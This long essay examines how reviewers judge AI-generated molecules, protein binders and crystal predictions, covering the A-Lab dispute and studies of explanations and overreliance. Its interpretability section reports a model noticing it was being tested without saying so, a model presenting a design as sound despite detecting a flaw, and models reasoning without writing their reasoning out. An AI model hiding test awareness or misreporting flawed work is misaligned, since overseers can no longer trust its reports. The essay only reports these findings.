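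Experienced chemists have good reasons to reject a molecule. *The Chemical Imitation Game* lists questions they ask, such as whether anyone can make it affordably, how the body will break it down, and whether it is new enough to patent. A generator trained only on the structures of known drugs may not account for any of these. But the GSK test scored molecules against chemists' opinions, so an active molecule that looked odd would have counted as a failure. If chemists at GSK disagreed with each other as much as those at Novartis did, they would also have rejected many of their colleagues' ideas.

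### From 36 million candidates to seven antibiotics

*Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae* describes a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that did reach laboratory testing. Krishnan and colleagues wanted new antibiotics for resistant bacteria. They used a neural network to screen more than 45 million fragments and compounds, then generated over 36 million new molecules, some without a starting fragment. After filtering the candidates, including for toxicity to human cells, they tested 24 compounds in the laboratory. Seven were active against bacteria, and one of these, NG1, reduced gonorrhoea infections in mice.

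Seven out of 24 is 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 51%. That result is useful for finding antibiotics, but it doesn't measure how well the filters and the people using them judged the other 36 million molecules. If one in 100,000 of those were active, the project would have passed over about 360 active molecules.

Missing some molecules that would have worked may not matter much to a drug project, which needs one good drug and can't test millions of molecules anyway. But judging the selection requires knowing how many of the rejected designs would have worked, because the false rejection rate depends on that number.

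### What 20 tests can hide

Suppose an AI produces 100 molecules, a chemist chooses 20, and eight of the 20 work in the laboratory. The chemist's hit rate is 40%. Here are four possibilities for the 80 molecules that nobody made:

| Rejected molecules that would have worked | Hit rate among the rejected | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87% | 0% |
| 12 | 15% | 85% | 60% |
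| 32 | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| 52 | 65% | 70% | 87% |

Suppose a chemist selects 20 of 100 AI-designed molecules for laboratory testing, and eight of them work. If 12 of the 80 rejected molecules would also have worked, the chemist has some skill, since the selected molecules work far more often than the rejected ones. If 32 would have worked, the chemist did no better than random selection, and if 52 would have worked, the chemist did worse. Testing only the selected molecules gives the same result in all three cases.

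Small projects with perfect results have the same problem. *Combating Antibacterial Resistance* describes 104 AI-generated peptides, or short proteins. A model predicted that 26 of them would be potent against bacteria, and laboratory tests confirmed that three peptides were active. Those three successes don't show how many, if any, of the 78 peptides with weaker predictions were also potent.

The remedy is to make and test a random sample of the rejected molecules. If the laboratory tests ten of the 80 and two work, the best estimate is that 16 of the 80 would have worked. The chemist would then have rejected 16 of 24 working molecules, or 67%. Ten is a small sample, so the true percentage could be anywhere from about 20% to 85%. If eight out of 40 worked, the range would narrow to roughly 50% to 75%.

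The sample has to be random. If the chemist picks the ten rejected molecules that came closest to acceptance, those ten will probably work more often than the other rejected molecules, and the estimate will be too high.

If 15% of the rejected molecules would work, giving four of the 20 places to a random sample of rejects would lose only one working molecule on average. The loss would be even smaller if the chemist gave up the four choices they were least sure of.

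Without a sample like this, a mistaken preference can last indefinitely. One chemist in the study by Kutchukian and colleagues strongly favoured certain structures of three joined rings, and another disliked them. If a project followed the second chemist, nobody would learn whether molecules with those structures worked, and a model trained on the project's results would have no data on them.

### An overlooked design that won

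Some protein design companies publish results for large numbers of designs, which offers a rare look at what selection leaves out. In 2024 the Swiss company Adaptyv Bio ran an open competition to design proteins that bind to EGFR, a cell-surface receptor involved in many cancers. According to *Crowdsourced Protein Design*, people submitted over 1,800 designs in two rounds, and the company made and measured 601 of them.

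In the second round, Adaptyv Bio ranked designs by three computed scores. Two came from AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures, and measured its confidence in how the design and EGFR would fit together. The third came from a language model trained on protein sequences and measured how natural the sequence looked. The company tested the 100 top-ranked designs, and its staff also chose one to five designs from each participant based on the quality and novelty of the participant's approach.

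Staff selected the winning design. Cradle's *Optimizing Cetuximab*, the winning company's own account, says that the scores placed its ten designs between 322nd and 623rd out of 1,131. The one that staff selected bound EGFR with a dissociation constant of 1.21 nanomolar (nM), where a lower number means tighter binding. The runner-up measured 5.18 nM, and a version of cetuximab, the cancer drug Cradle had started from, measured 9.94 nM.

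Adaptyv then gave Cradle free tests as part of its prize. Cradle used them on its nine untested entries and two more designs made in the same way, and all 11 bound strongly. Cradle estimated that its 12 designs would have taken the top 12 places. The computed ranking had therefore placed ten strong binders outside the top 100, and people had chosen one of those ten for testing.

The staff could take at most five designs from anyone, so it would be unfair to call the other nine human errors. The nine also aren't a random sample of the rejected designs. Each differed from cetuximab at only ten positions, and Cradle had left the binding parts unchanged, so they had a much better chance of success than a protein designed from scratch. An expert who knew this could reasonably have overruled the scores.

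*What we learned about binder design from the Adaptyv competition* (Naughton, 2024) compares the computed ranking with the laboratory results for the 400 designs tested in that round. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no relationship. Among the top 200 designs, there was no correlation. Naughton suggests that the scores can separate hopeless designs from plausible ones but don't predict which plausible ones will bind best.

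Testing mostly high-scoring designs also makes a score look less useful than it is. Suppose 40% of designs with high scores bind, compared with 35% of those with middling scores and 5% of those with low scores. A laboratory that tests only the high and middling groups will see almost no difference between them and may stop using the score, even though the score allowed it to exclude the designs least likely to bind.

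### Tests of every design on the list

The most complete results come from a test in which nobody discarded any of the final designs. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, designed proteins to bind 16 targets. In each campaign, the AI chose where on the target to bind, ran the design software, and ranked its best 30 designs per target. Two outside laboratories made and measured the designs without knowing their rank. One target clumped together and gave no usable data. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound.

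The ranking was informative. Across 41 lists of 30 designs, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, as did 39% of the top ten and 28% of all 30. A laboratory that tested only the top ten from each list would have found about 160 binders and missed about 190 among the remaining designs, 23% of which bound. As a review step, this cut-off has a catch rate of 72%, a false rejection rate of 54% and a d′ of about 0.5, which is a weak ability to tell good designs from bad. Calculating these three measures required testing the lower-ranked designs too.

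An AI reviewed these designs, and its ranking closely followed their computed scores. No human expert ranked the same designs, so it is unknown whether one would have done better. The scores were also of little use in predicting when all the designs for a target would fail. None of the 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, bound to it, yet their scores were only slightly lower than those of the designs for VEGF-A, a human growth factor, where 54 of 90 bound.

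All 30 designs on each list had already passed heavy filtering, so the false rejection rate for the whole process is unknown. On one target, the inflammatory protein TNFα, Shanehsazzadeh also ordered 30 designs that Claude had scored but left off its list. Two of these bound, the same number as among Claude's 30. Claude's final selection may therefore have added little on this target, but with so few binders the two sets could easily differ in quality. The extra designs were chosen by a rule based on the computed scores, so they don't represent the rest of the pool either.

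The laboratory results were themselves slightly uncertain. The two laboratories used different methods, and their results agreed for 89% of the designs that both had measured (κ = 0.71). They agreed much more than chemists choosing molecules do, but a reviewer scored against only one laboratory would still have some answers marked incorrectly.

Six of the targets had been used in Adaptyv's competitions, which allows a rough comparison with human designers. Adaptyv says Claude beat the hit rates of all its competitions. Shanehsazzadeh's figures support that for four of the six. On RBX1, for example, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 competition entries. On the enzyme 15-PGDH, Adaptyv reports a success rate more than three times as high, but this compares one binder out of 30 with one out of 106. Claude also had access to the results of four of the competitions while it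 worked.

Testing thousands of designs together can lower the cost enough that no one has to select which ones to test. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, by Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues, describes the Bits to Binders competition, in which teams submitted 12,000 small proteins meant to direct immune cells against CD20, a protein found on some cancer cells. The organisers screened the designs as a pool and found 707 hits, or about 6%. Individual teams' hit rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%.

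Kosonocky and colleagues had results for both good and bad designs, so they could estimate what a filter would have done. Filtering on the features they identified would have nearly doubled the hit rate, but they found those features in the same data, so the gain may be smaller on new designs. A filter can also raise the hit rate while rejecting many good designs. If one doubled the rate to 12% by keeping 3,000 of the 12,000 designs, it would keep about 350 hits and discard about as many.

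## The A-Lab dispute: when the physical test itself was misread

A protein design can be tested fairly directly by measuring whether it binds its target. Identifying a new solid material is harder, because chemists can have the powder and still disagree about what it is. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days. The dispute that followed was over what the robots' powders were and whether anyone had made them before.

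### How the A-Lab chose, made and identified its targets

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of known and computed crystals. The Berkeley group kept computed compounds that were calculated to be stable or nearly so and did not appear in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of crystals that people have made. A compound counts as stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The group also accepted compounds whose energy was less than 10 thousandths of an electronvolt (10 meV) per atom above that of the lowest-energy mixture. It removed compounds containing radioactive, rare or toxic elements, along with compositions it found in a handbook or in a text-mined collection of more than 24,000 papers. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 were expected to survive in air, and the group chose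 58 of these with readily available ingredients.

For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and placed it in an X-ray instrument. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program used the result to propose a new recipe. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and by its own analysis 37% produced their target.

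That analysis relied on powder X-ray diffraction. A crystal consists of evenly spaced layers of atoms, and X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other only at certain angles. These angles follow Bragg's law,

λ = 2d sin θ,

where λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers and θ is the angle at which the rays meet them. Instruments record 2θ, the total change in the rays' direction. With X-rays from a copper source (λ = 1.54 ångströms, or Å, where an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), layers 4.2 Å apart give a peak at about 21°. The crystals in a powder face in all directions, so a single scan records every peak, and the pattern of angles and heights serves as a fingerprint.

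If a powder contains several substances, their fingerprints overlap. In the A-Lab, a neural network first suggested which substances were present. A second program then carried out a Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern that the proposed crystals should give, then adjusts the layer spacings, the amount of each substance and the peak widths until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

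R = √[Σ w(measured − calculated)² / Σ w(measured)²],

where the sums cover every angle in the scan and w gives more weight to the more precise readings. The refinement program had learned by trial and error, with a reward for lowering this number. According to the supplement to the paper, its training data consisted of eight patterns from samples of one compound, a lithium manganese oxide.

A low mismatch shows that the proposed crystals could explain the pattern, but other crystals might explain it just as well.

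### Atoms that share a position

The main difficulty was compositional disorder, in which two or more elements share the same set of positions in a crystal at random. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, can mix in any proportion to form a solid solution, in which each metal position holds either sodium or potassium. About 55% of the structures were disordered in the large crystal database that *Quantitative trends in 8 physical properties of 115000 inorganic compounds* (2018) used to train a model.

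Standard quantum-mechanical calculations need a whole atom in each position, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. It may therefore represent a disordered material as one or more ordered arrangements of the same atoms. A search for computed crystals missing from the ICSD can return these arrangements as new materials, even if the ICSD already contains the disordered version.

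Heat favours disorder, but the stability calculations apply at absolute zero. Random mixing of two metals increases a crystal's entropy and so lowers its free energy by

−kT[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

for each metal atom, where x is the share of one metal, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. For an oxide with one nickel atom to three magnesium atoms at 1,000 °C, this is about 62 meV per metal atom, or 31 meV per atom if the oxygen is included. An ordered arrangement would need an energy advantage of at least that size to be the stable form in the furnace. The estimate assumes perfectly random mixing, but it is about three times the margin that the Berkeley group allowed in its test of stability.

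### The re-examination

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on X soon after the paper appeared, as Chemistry World (2024) reported. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, then proposed a fuller check. This became Leeman, Liu and colleagues' *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), which covers all 43 compounds the A-Lab group said it had made, including two that people had finished by hand.

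Leeman and colleagues did not have the samples. They traced the measured patterns from published graphs and refitted many of them with the same software the A-Lab used. They also asked whether known substances, including leftover ingredients, could explain each pattern. They do not claim their own fits are definitive.

They counted four kinds of error in the 36 samples that the Berkeley group had classed as full successes, meaning the target made up more than half of the product. Some samples had more than one kind of error.

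| Error | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 |

For Ba₂ZrSnO₆, a barium oxide containing zirconium and tin, the A-Lab's calculated pattern fit poorly and left many significant peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances, two of which were unreacted ingredients. In their fit, the known compound closest to the target made up only 21% of the sample by weight. A model with four substances usually fits better because it has more numbers to adjust, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the unexplained peaks matched the ingredients.

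Palgrave told Chemistry World that the automated refinements were "completely novice human level". Part of the problem is that a single measure of mismatch treats all discrepancies alike. Leeman and colleagues point out that a slightly wrong peak shape can raise the measure as much as a missing peak, although a missing peak may mean that the whole structure is wrong.

The magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄ shows how a small peak can decide the matter. The Materials Project predicted a crystal with nickel at the corners of a cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces. Layers with equal numbers of nickel and magnesium atoms would then alternate with layers in which magnesium is the only metal. At about 21°, the waves from neighbouring layers arrive exactly out of step, so what remains is

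(Ni + Mg) − (Mg + Mg) = Ni − Mg.

The scattering from the oxygen atoms cancels because each layer has the same number of them. Electrons scatter the X-rays, and nickel has 28 electrons to magnesium's 12, so an ordered crystal should give a peak at this angle. If the metals are mixed at random, every layer has the same average composition and there is no peak.

The A-Lab's sample gave no such peak. The structure file that the Berkeley group used for its fit also had the two metals mixed at random, although the paper counted the predicted compound as a success. Leeman and colleagues then estimated the composition from the size of the repeating cube, which changes almost in proportion as one metal replaces the other. The cube measures 4.214 Å in magnesium oxide, 4.172 Å in nickel oxide and 4.203 Å in the group's file. Nickel's share of the metal atoms is therefore about

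(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

which agrees with the one in four of the formula. So the product had the right elements in the right proportions, but it belonged to a series of mixed oxides that chemists had studied for decades. The corrected supplement to the A-Lab paper cites a 1992 study that covers this composition.

Other cases were harder to settle, some because the elements involved scatter X-rays almost equally. Tin and antimony differ by only one electron, so the ordered and disordered versions of one target, a lead oxide containing both, have nearly identical patterns. Chemists had reported disordered versions of this target and four similar ones in the 1980s. For a vanadium oxide containing magnesium and copper, order would have produced a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

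Since 24 of the 36 samples lacked evidence of order, Leeman and colleagues concluded that two-thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds. They accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%), but they found earlier reports of all three and so counted no new discoveries. That count depends partly on dates, because the product they found most convincing, CaFe₂P₂O₉, has the same composition as the mineral crocobelonite. According to the A-Lab supplement, the mineral's description came out after the A-Lab group had submitted its paper. Leeman and colleagues also noted that other routes might still produce the predicted ordered compounds.

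### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the Berkeley group, responded on LinkedIn in December 2023. Ceder supplied more data and maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds, but had "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". Ceder wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what the best human could do. That is a fair answer to complaints about the quality of the fits, but it does not address whether the compounds were new.

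Szymanski and colleagues issued a formal correction in January 2026, according to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (2026). In the *Author Correction*, they report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes. Results for the other four were inconclusive because known substances gave similar patterns. Szymanski and colleagues removed the 41st compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

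The A-Lab team also explained that they had meant "novel" as new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The original paper had gone further, saying that the team knew of no previous synthesis reports for 52 of the 58 targets. The corrected version, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, drops "novel" from the title and acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets.

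| Account | Targets | Judged to have been made | Judged new to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, November 2023 | 58 | 41, plus 2 with human help | Most |
| Leeman and colleagues, March 2024 | 58 | 3 | None |
| Corrected paper, January 2026 | 57 | 36, plus 2 with human help; 4 inconclusive | No longer claimed |

The correction and Leeman and colleagues' analysis each cover 36 compounds, but the two sets differ. Leeman and colleagues included the two compounds that people had finished by hand and left out seven partial successes.

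The two sides now agree that the original paper did not establish the discovery of 41 materials new to science, and that people can fit the diffraction patterns better than the A-Lab's software did. They still disagree about what counts as making a target material. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered product as a success if it has the target's overall composition and crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues object that the ordering of atoms can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties, and that this ordering was often the only new thing about the predicted material. The broader definition is reasonable for judging whether a robot can combine certain elements into a certain type of crystal, but too generous for judging whether the predicted material exists.

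The other disagreement is about the measurements. Of the 36 samples in Leeman and colleagues' table, 16 lacked evidence of order but did not have a very poor fit, and many of these might count as successes under the Berkeley definition. Changing the definition would not resolve the objection to the 18 samples with very poor fits. For those, the Berkeley group relies on its new manual analysis, which it says gave a satisfactory fit for each of its 36 successes only when the target was included. This addresses the complaint that the group had not properly considered alternatives, but how well depends on which ones it tried. The re-analysis also used only diffraction patterns, although Leeman and colleagues had asked for measurements of chemical composition as well.

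The A-Lab's flaw rate depends heavily on which analysis is taken as ground truth. If the Berkeley re-analysis is right, at most four of the 40 identifications were wrong, a residual flaw rate of up to 10%. Leeman and colleagues considered at least 40 of the 43 unproven, or 93%. If the re-analysis is right, the critics rejected many sound results, but nobody has independently settled enough cases to calculate their false rejection rate.

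### Who checked the patterns, and when

Before publication, members of the Berkeley group manually analysed patterns when the automated fit was poor, and if they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the structure. They therefore seem to have recognised the disorder in cases like Mg₃NiO₄ without concluding that the material might already be known.

*Nature* received the paper on 16 May 2023 and accepted it on 10 October, after peer review. To test the claim of novelty fully, a referee would have had to compare dozens of patterns with the crystallographic literature. That is a lot to expect of a referee, given that reviewers in the planted-error experiments missed about 70% of the major errors in ordinary medical papers.

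The paper appeared online on 29 November. Palgrave soon posted criticisms and also set them out in a letter to *Nature*, according to VentureBeat. Leeman and colleagues submitted their full analysis to *PRX Energy* on 30 January 2024, and it was published by 7 March. The correction took almost two more years, and this time referees examined the re-analysed patterns.

The outside crystallographers knew these families of compounds well enough to suspect that the predictions were ordered versions of known materials. They also had the patterns and structure files, which the Berkeley group had published. Without the files, they could not have discovered that the structure fitted for Mg₃NiO₄ differed from the predicted one. The paper was also famous, and a less prominent one might never attract specialists willing to check 43 compounds unpaid, so the speed of this check is weak evidence of how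 often outsiders catch such errors.

### GNoME and MatterGen

Larger collections of predictions have the same problem. Google DeepMind announced in 2023 that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. The company expected about 380,000 of them to be stable and called this "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the compounds were both new and useful. Their critique led The Stack to describe the company's claims as misleading.

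*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports that manual inspection has linked many GNoME structures to plausible disordered parents in the ICSD. It also cites predictive studies suggesting that most GNoME structures are prone to disorder. A structure with a known disordered parent may not be a new material. A structure that is only prone to disorder could still be new, but chemists who tried to make it might not get the ordered crystal that GNoME predicted.

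*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) identifies 17 structures predicted by GNoME that chemists had recently made. This does not give a success rate, because it is unknown how many of the other predicted structures chemists have tried to make.

The developers of MatterGen, a generative model that Microsoft presented in January 2025, did try to allow for disorder with a novelty check meant to match ordered predictions with disordered structures, according to *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026). They chose to make one predicted compound, an oxide of tantalum and chromium with the formula TaCr₂O₆. The two metals shared positions at random in the product, which the developers reported as a new compound with one part tantalum to two parts chromium.

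*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) compares this product with a compound first reported in 1971 that contains equal parts of the two metals. The repeating units of the two crystals differ in size by 0.03% in one direction and 0.6% in another. The oxygen atoms seem to be in different places, but they match to within the measurement error once one structure is rotated by 90°. The older compound was in the reference data that the MatterGen team used to check for novelty.

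Juelsholt also refitted the published pattern and estimated that 43% of the metal atoms were tantalum, which is closer to the known compound's 50% than to the predicted 33%. The developers' fit had assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Juelsholt's fit is statistically better, but it needed a correction for an instrument whose details the developers had not published. Juelsholt therefore accepts that the 43% could be wrong too.

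Again, whether the material is new depends on the definition. Nobody had reported the exact ratio of one to two, but chemists already knew that tantalum and chromium can mix in this structure at any tantalum share up to about 65%. Someone could claim almost unlimited discoveries by choosing unreported ratios within that range. A new ratio would still be valuable if it performed better, but this one did not. Its bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, was 169 gigapascals, compared with 181 for the known compound.

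### Errors in the reference databases

Novelty checks depend on databases that contain errors. According to the 2018 work on crystal data, 5% of the entries needed correction for at least one misprint in the original publication. Juelsholt found that the Materials Project lists another tantalum chromium oxide as experimentally verified, but with a structure that the material does not adopt at that composition.

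A wrong crystal structure can look reasonable for years. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in LuNiSn₄, a compound of lutetium, nickel and tin. An earlier team had concluded that some of its tin atoms form three flat square grids. Their report contained warning signs, including tin positions only 1.0 to 1.5 Å apart, which is too close for real atoms. Zhang and colleagues, who include Schoop, grew single crystals, which usually give much clearer evidence of structure than powders. They found that the tin atoms in the middle layer form pairs, which gives the crystal a different symmetry, and that the square grid in the earlier model was an average of the real positions.

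People had made this mistake without AI, and it then spread. The Materials Project lists several related compounds with the same wrong symmetry. Its calculations let the atoms move but preserve the symmetry of the starting structure, so the atoms could get close to the correct arrangement but not reach it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the correct structure is lower in energy by 36 to 77 meV per atom, several times the 10 meV margin that the Berkeley group used to choose its targets. An error of this size could easily change which compounds a laboratory makes.

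Checking for duplicates by database labels can also give wrong results. Zhang and colleagues had discovered a gadolinium compound with the same structure as LuNiSn₄, and they compared it with database entries by measuring the distance between their arrangements of atoms. The closest match, at 0.04 Å, was the misassigned LuNiSn₄ entry, even though its listed symmetry was different. Two unrelated compounds that shared the new compound's symmetry and pattern of atomic sites were at least 20 times further away. The search ran on an ordinary desktop computer, so laboratories could use it to find near-duplicates before asking an expert to examine the rest.

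### What automated laboratories still leave to experts

Automated analysis has improved since the A-Lab paper. *Dara* (2025) introduces a tool that considers several explanations for each diffraction pattern, and its developers compared its results with human analysis. Dairaghi reports that the A-Lab group's updated framework also flags ambiguous results for a human expert.

This should help when the software has the right alternatives to compare. If the known disordered compound is missing from its list, or the list contains a wrong structure, the software may report a confident match that no expert ever sees. Experts could estimate how often this happens by checking a random sample of the confident results as well as the flagged ones.

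Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to do the analysis. For example, if an expert needed half a day to check each claim of a new compound, the A-Lab's original 41 claims would take about 20 working days, longer than the A-Lab took to produce them.

Experts also have to decide what further evidence a claim needs. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated experiments, distinguishes carrying out the intended experiment from producing a record that supports a scientific claim, which requires independent confirmation. Scanning the A-Lab's oxide of lead, tin and antimony again on the same instrument would provide little confirmation, because the ordered and disordered versions would still look almost the same.

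A different kind of measurement may help when repeating an X-ray measurement does not. Chemists have used neutron diffraction to study how nickel and cobalt are arranged in a phosphate, because X-rays barely distinguish the two metals. Three of the A-Lab's reported successes were phosphates that should have contained calcium, and Leeman and colleagues could not tell from the X-ray patterns whether any calcium had entered the crystals. Measuring the composition of the crystals could show whether it had, but measuring the whole powder might not, since the result would include any calcium left in unreacted ingredients.

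## Explanations, second readers and other aids for the reviewer

The crystallographers who re-examined the A-Lab's results had the data files, specialist knowledge of the literature and a reason to be suspicious. Most people who review AI output have fewer of these advantages. Explanations, changes of procedure, planted errors and a second AI reader could all help them. An aid should make reviewers reject more flawed outputs without rejecting many more sound ones. Few experiments have measured rejections of both kinds of output, and most of those used members of the public.

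### When seeing the formula hid the error

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works notice when it goes wrong. Across four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, but only some saw the formula behind the predictions. In the simplest version, the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

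One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they would be worth in so small a home. Anyone reading the formula could have worked this out, but people who were shown the formula corrected the predicted price less than people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.003). A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

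The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price. They also asked about a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, whose price was known. People who saw the model's formula again made larger errors than those who did not, and people with no model at all made the smallest errors. On ordinary apartments the model helped, and people would have done better still by copying its predictions.

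The participants had understood the formula. Those who saw the simplest version were the best at predicting the model's price, so understanding the model did not make them better at noticing its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers drew attention away from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a red notice saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The notice made people depart further from the model's price, and among those who saw it, seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

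These experiments measured how far people moved away from a bad price, not how often they caught the error. An estate agent would probably spot three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without a notice, so the harm may be smaller for experts. Engineering software could easily give a similar notice, such as a warning that a bracket is unlike anything in its surrogate model's training data. The surrogate's errors are likely to be largest for such designs, but the engineer would still have to find out whether anything was wrong with the bracket.

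### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations worked better in some of the experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). Across five studies, 731 online workers had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path through the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall somewhere.

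The highlighted path made no clear difference in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Tracing a highlighted line is much easier than solving a maze of that size, whereas a small maze takes little effort either way. Giving the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, because following the list was nearly as tiresome as solving the maze.

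Another version turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but with so small a sample, the 95% upper limit on the share who would ever accept one is still about 18%. Software that can tell where a path crosses a wall could also reject the path by itself. The result is evidence that people act on an error once it is plainly visible, but it provides little evidence about errors that the software cannot detect.

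Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results by costs and benefits. In the simplest form of that argument, a check that always finds the error is worth making if

c < qL,

where c is the cost of the check, q is the chance that the output is wrong and L is the loss from accepting a wrong one. Suppose 5% of a tool's brackets are flawed and each flaw that gets through costs 20 hours of rework. A check is then worth up to one hour. A two-hour simulation doesn't pay, but a ten-minute hand calculation does. If the tool improves until only 0.5% of its brackets are flawed, the limit drops to six minutes, and even the hand calculation stops paying. A reviewer who reasons this way will check less as the tool gets better, and will miss a larger share of the flaws that remain.

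What a reviewer loses by missing an error matters as much as the effort of checking. In the fourth maze study, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the payment was higher. A cracked bracket can cost far more than 20 hours' work, but the reviewer may not have to pay for it.

This may explain why the explanations in the bracket experiments had no detectable effect. Nandy and colleagues showed half of one group a similar bracket that the model would also have suggested. They chose an example because the workings of a structural model are hard to put into words, and earlier research had found that people consider examples easier to understand than probability scores. But a participant checking the suggestion had to compare two masses, two displacements and two printing times that were already on a graph, and seeing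 a third bracket did not make that comparison any quicker.

The null result is also weak evidence that the example does not help. The median participant rejected one more of the six wrong suggestions with the example than without it. A benefit of that size would be valuable, but the experiment was too small to confirm it or rule it out.

A generated bracket could come with a short hand calculation of the stress at its narrowest section, which an engineer can redo with a calculator. A requirement written by a language model could cite the number of its source clause. Both give the reviewer something quick to test. A fluent paragraph on why the design is sound helps much less, because the reviewer has to do the original work to find out whether it is true.

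### Tools that read a model's internals

Explaining a design is different from examining the model that produced it. Interpretability researchers study a neural network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that turns these numbers into text. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry much of the same information.

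That training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the tool in an audit and found cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but did not mention it. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

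A language model can detect a flaw and still present its design as sound, as happened with some of the impossible engineering problems. A tool that reads the model's activations might show reviewers that it had detected the flaw. The tool would help much less if the model had used the wrong load, because the activations would reflect the same error. Someone would still have to check the load against the real world.

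Reading what a model writes about its own reasoning is becoming less dependable too. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning out. An engineer who reads an agent's log to see how it chose a boundary condition may therefore find less of its reasoning there. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that should produce results within six to 18 months. Its tools already support production monitors, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

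In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into simpler features, to ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 interpretable features in a single layer, corresponding to as many as 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites. These features could show a biologist which parts of a sequence the model treats as important. But nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether the biologist would then reject more of the proteins that fail to bind, or an equivalent experiment for mechanical parts.

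### Deciding before seeing the answer

Changing the procedure can be simpler than adding a new tool. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three procedures meant to make people think before accepting an AI's answer. Some participants decided first and could revise their decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

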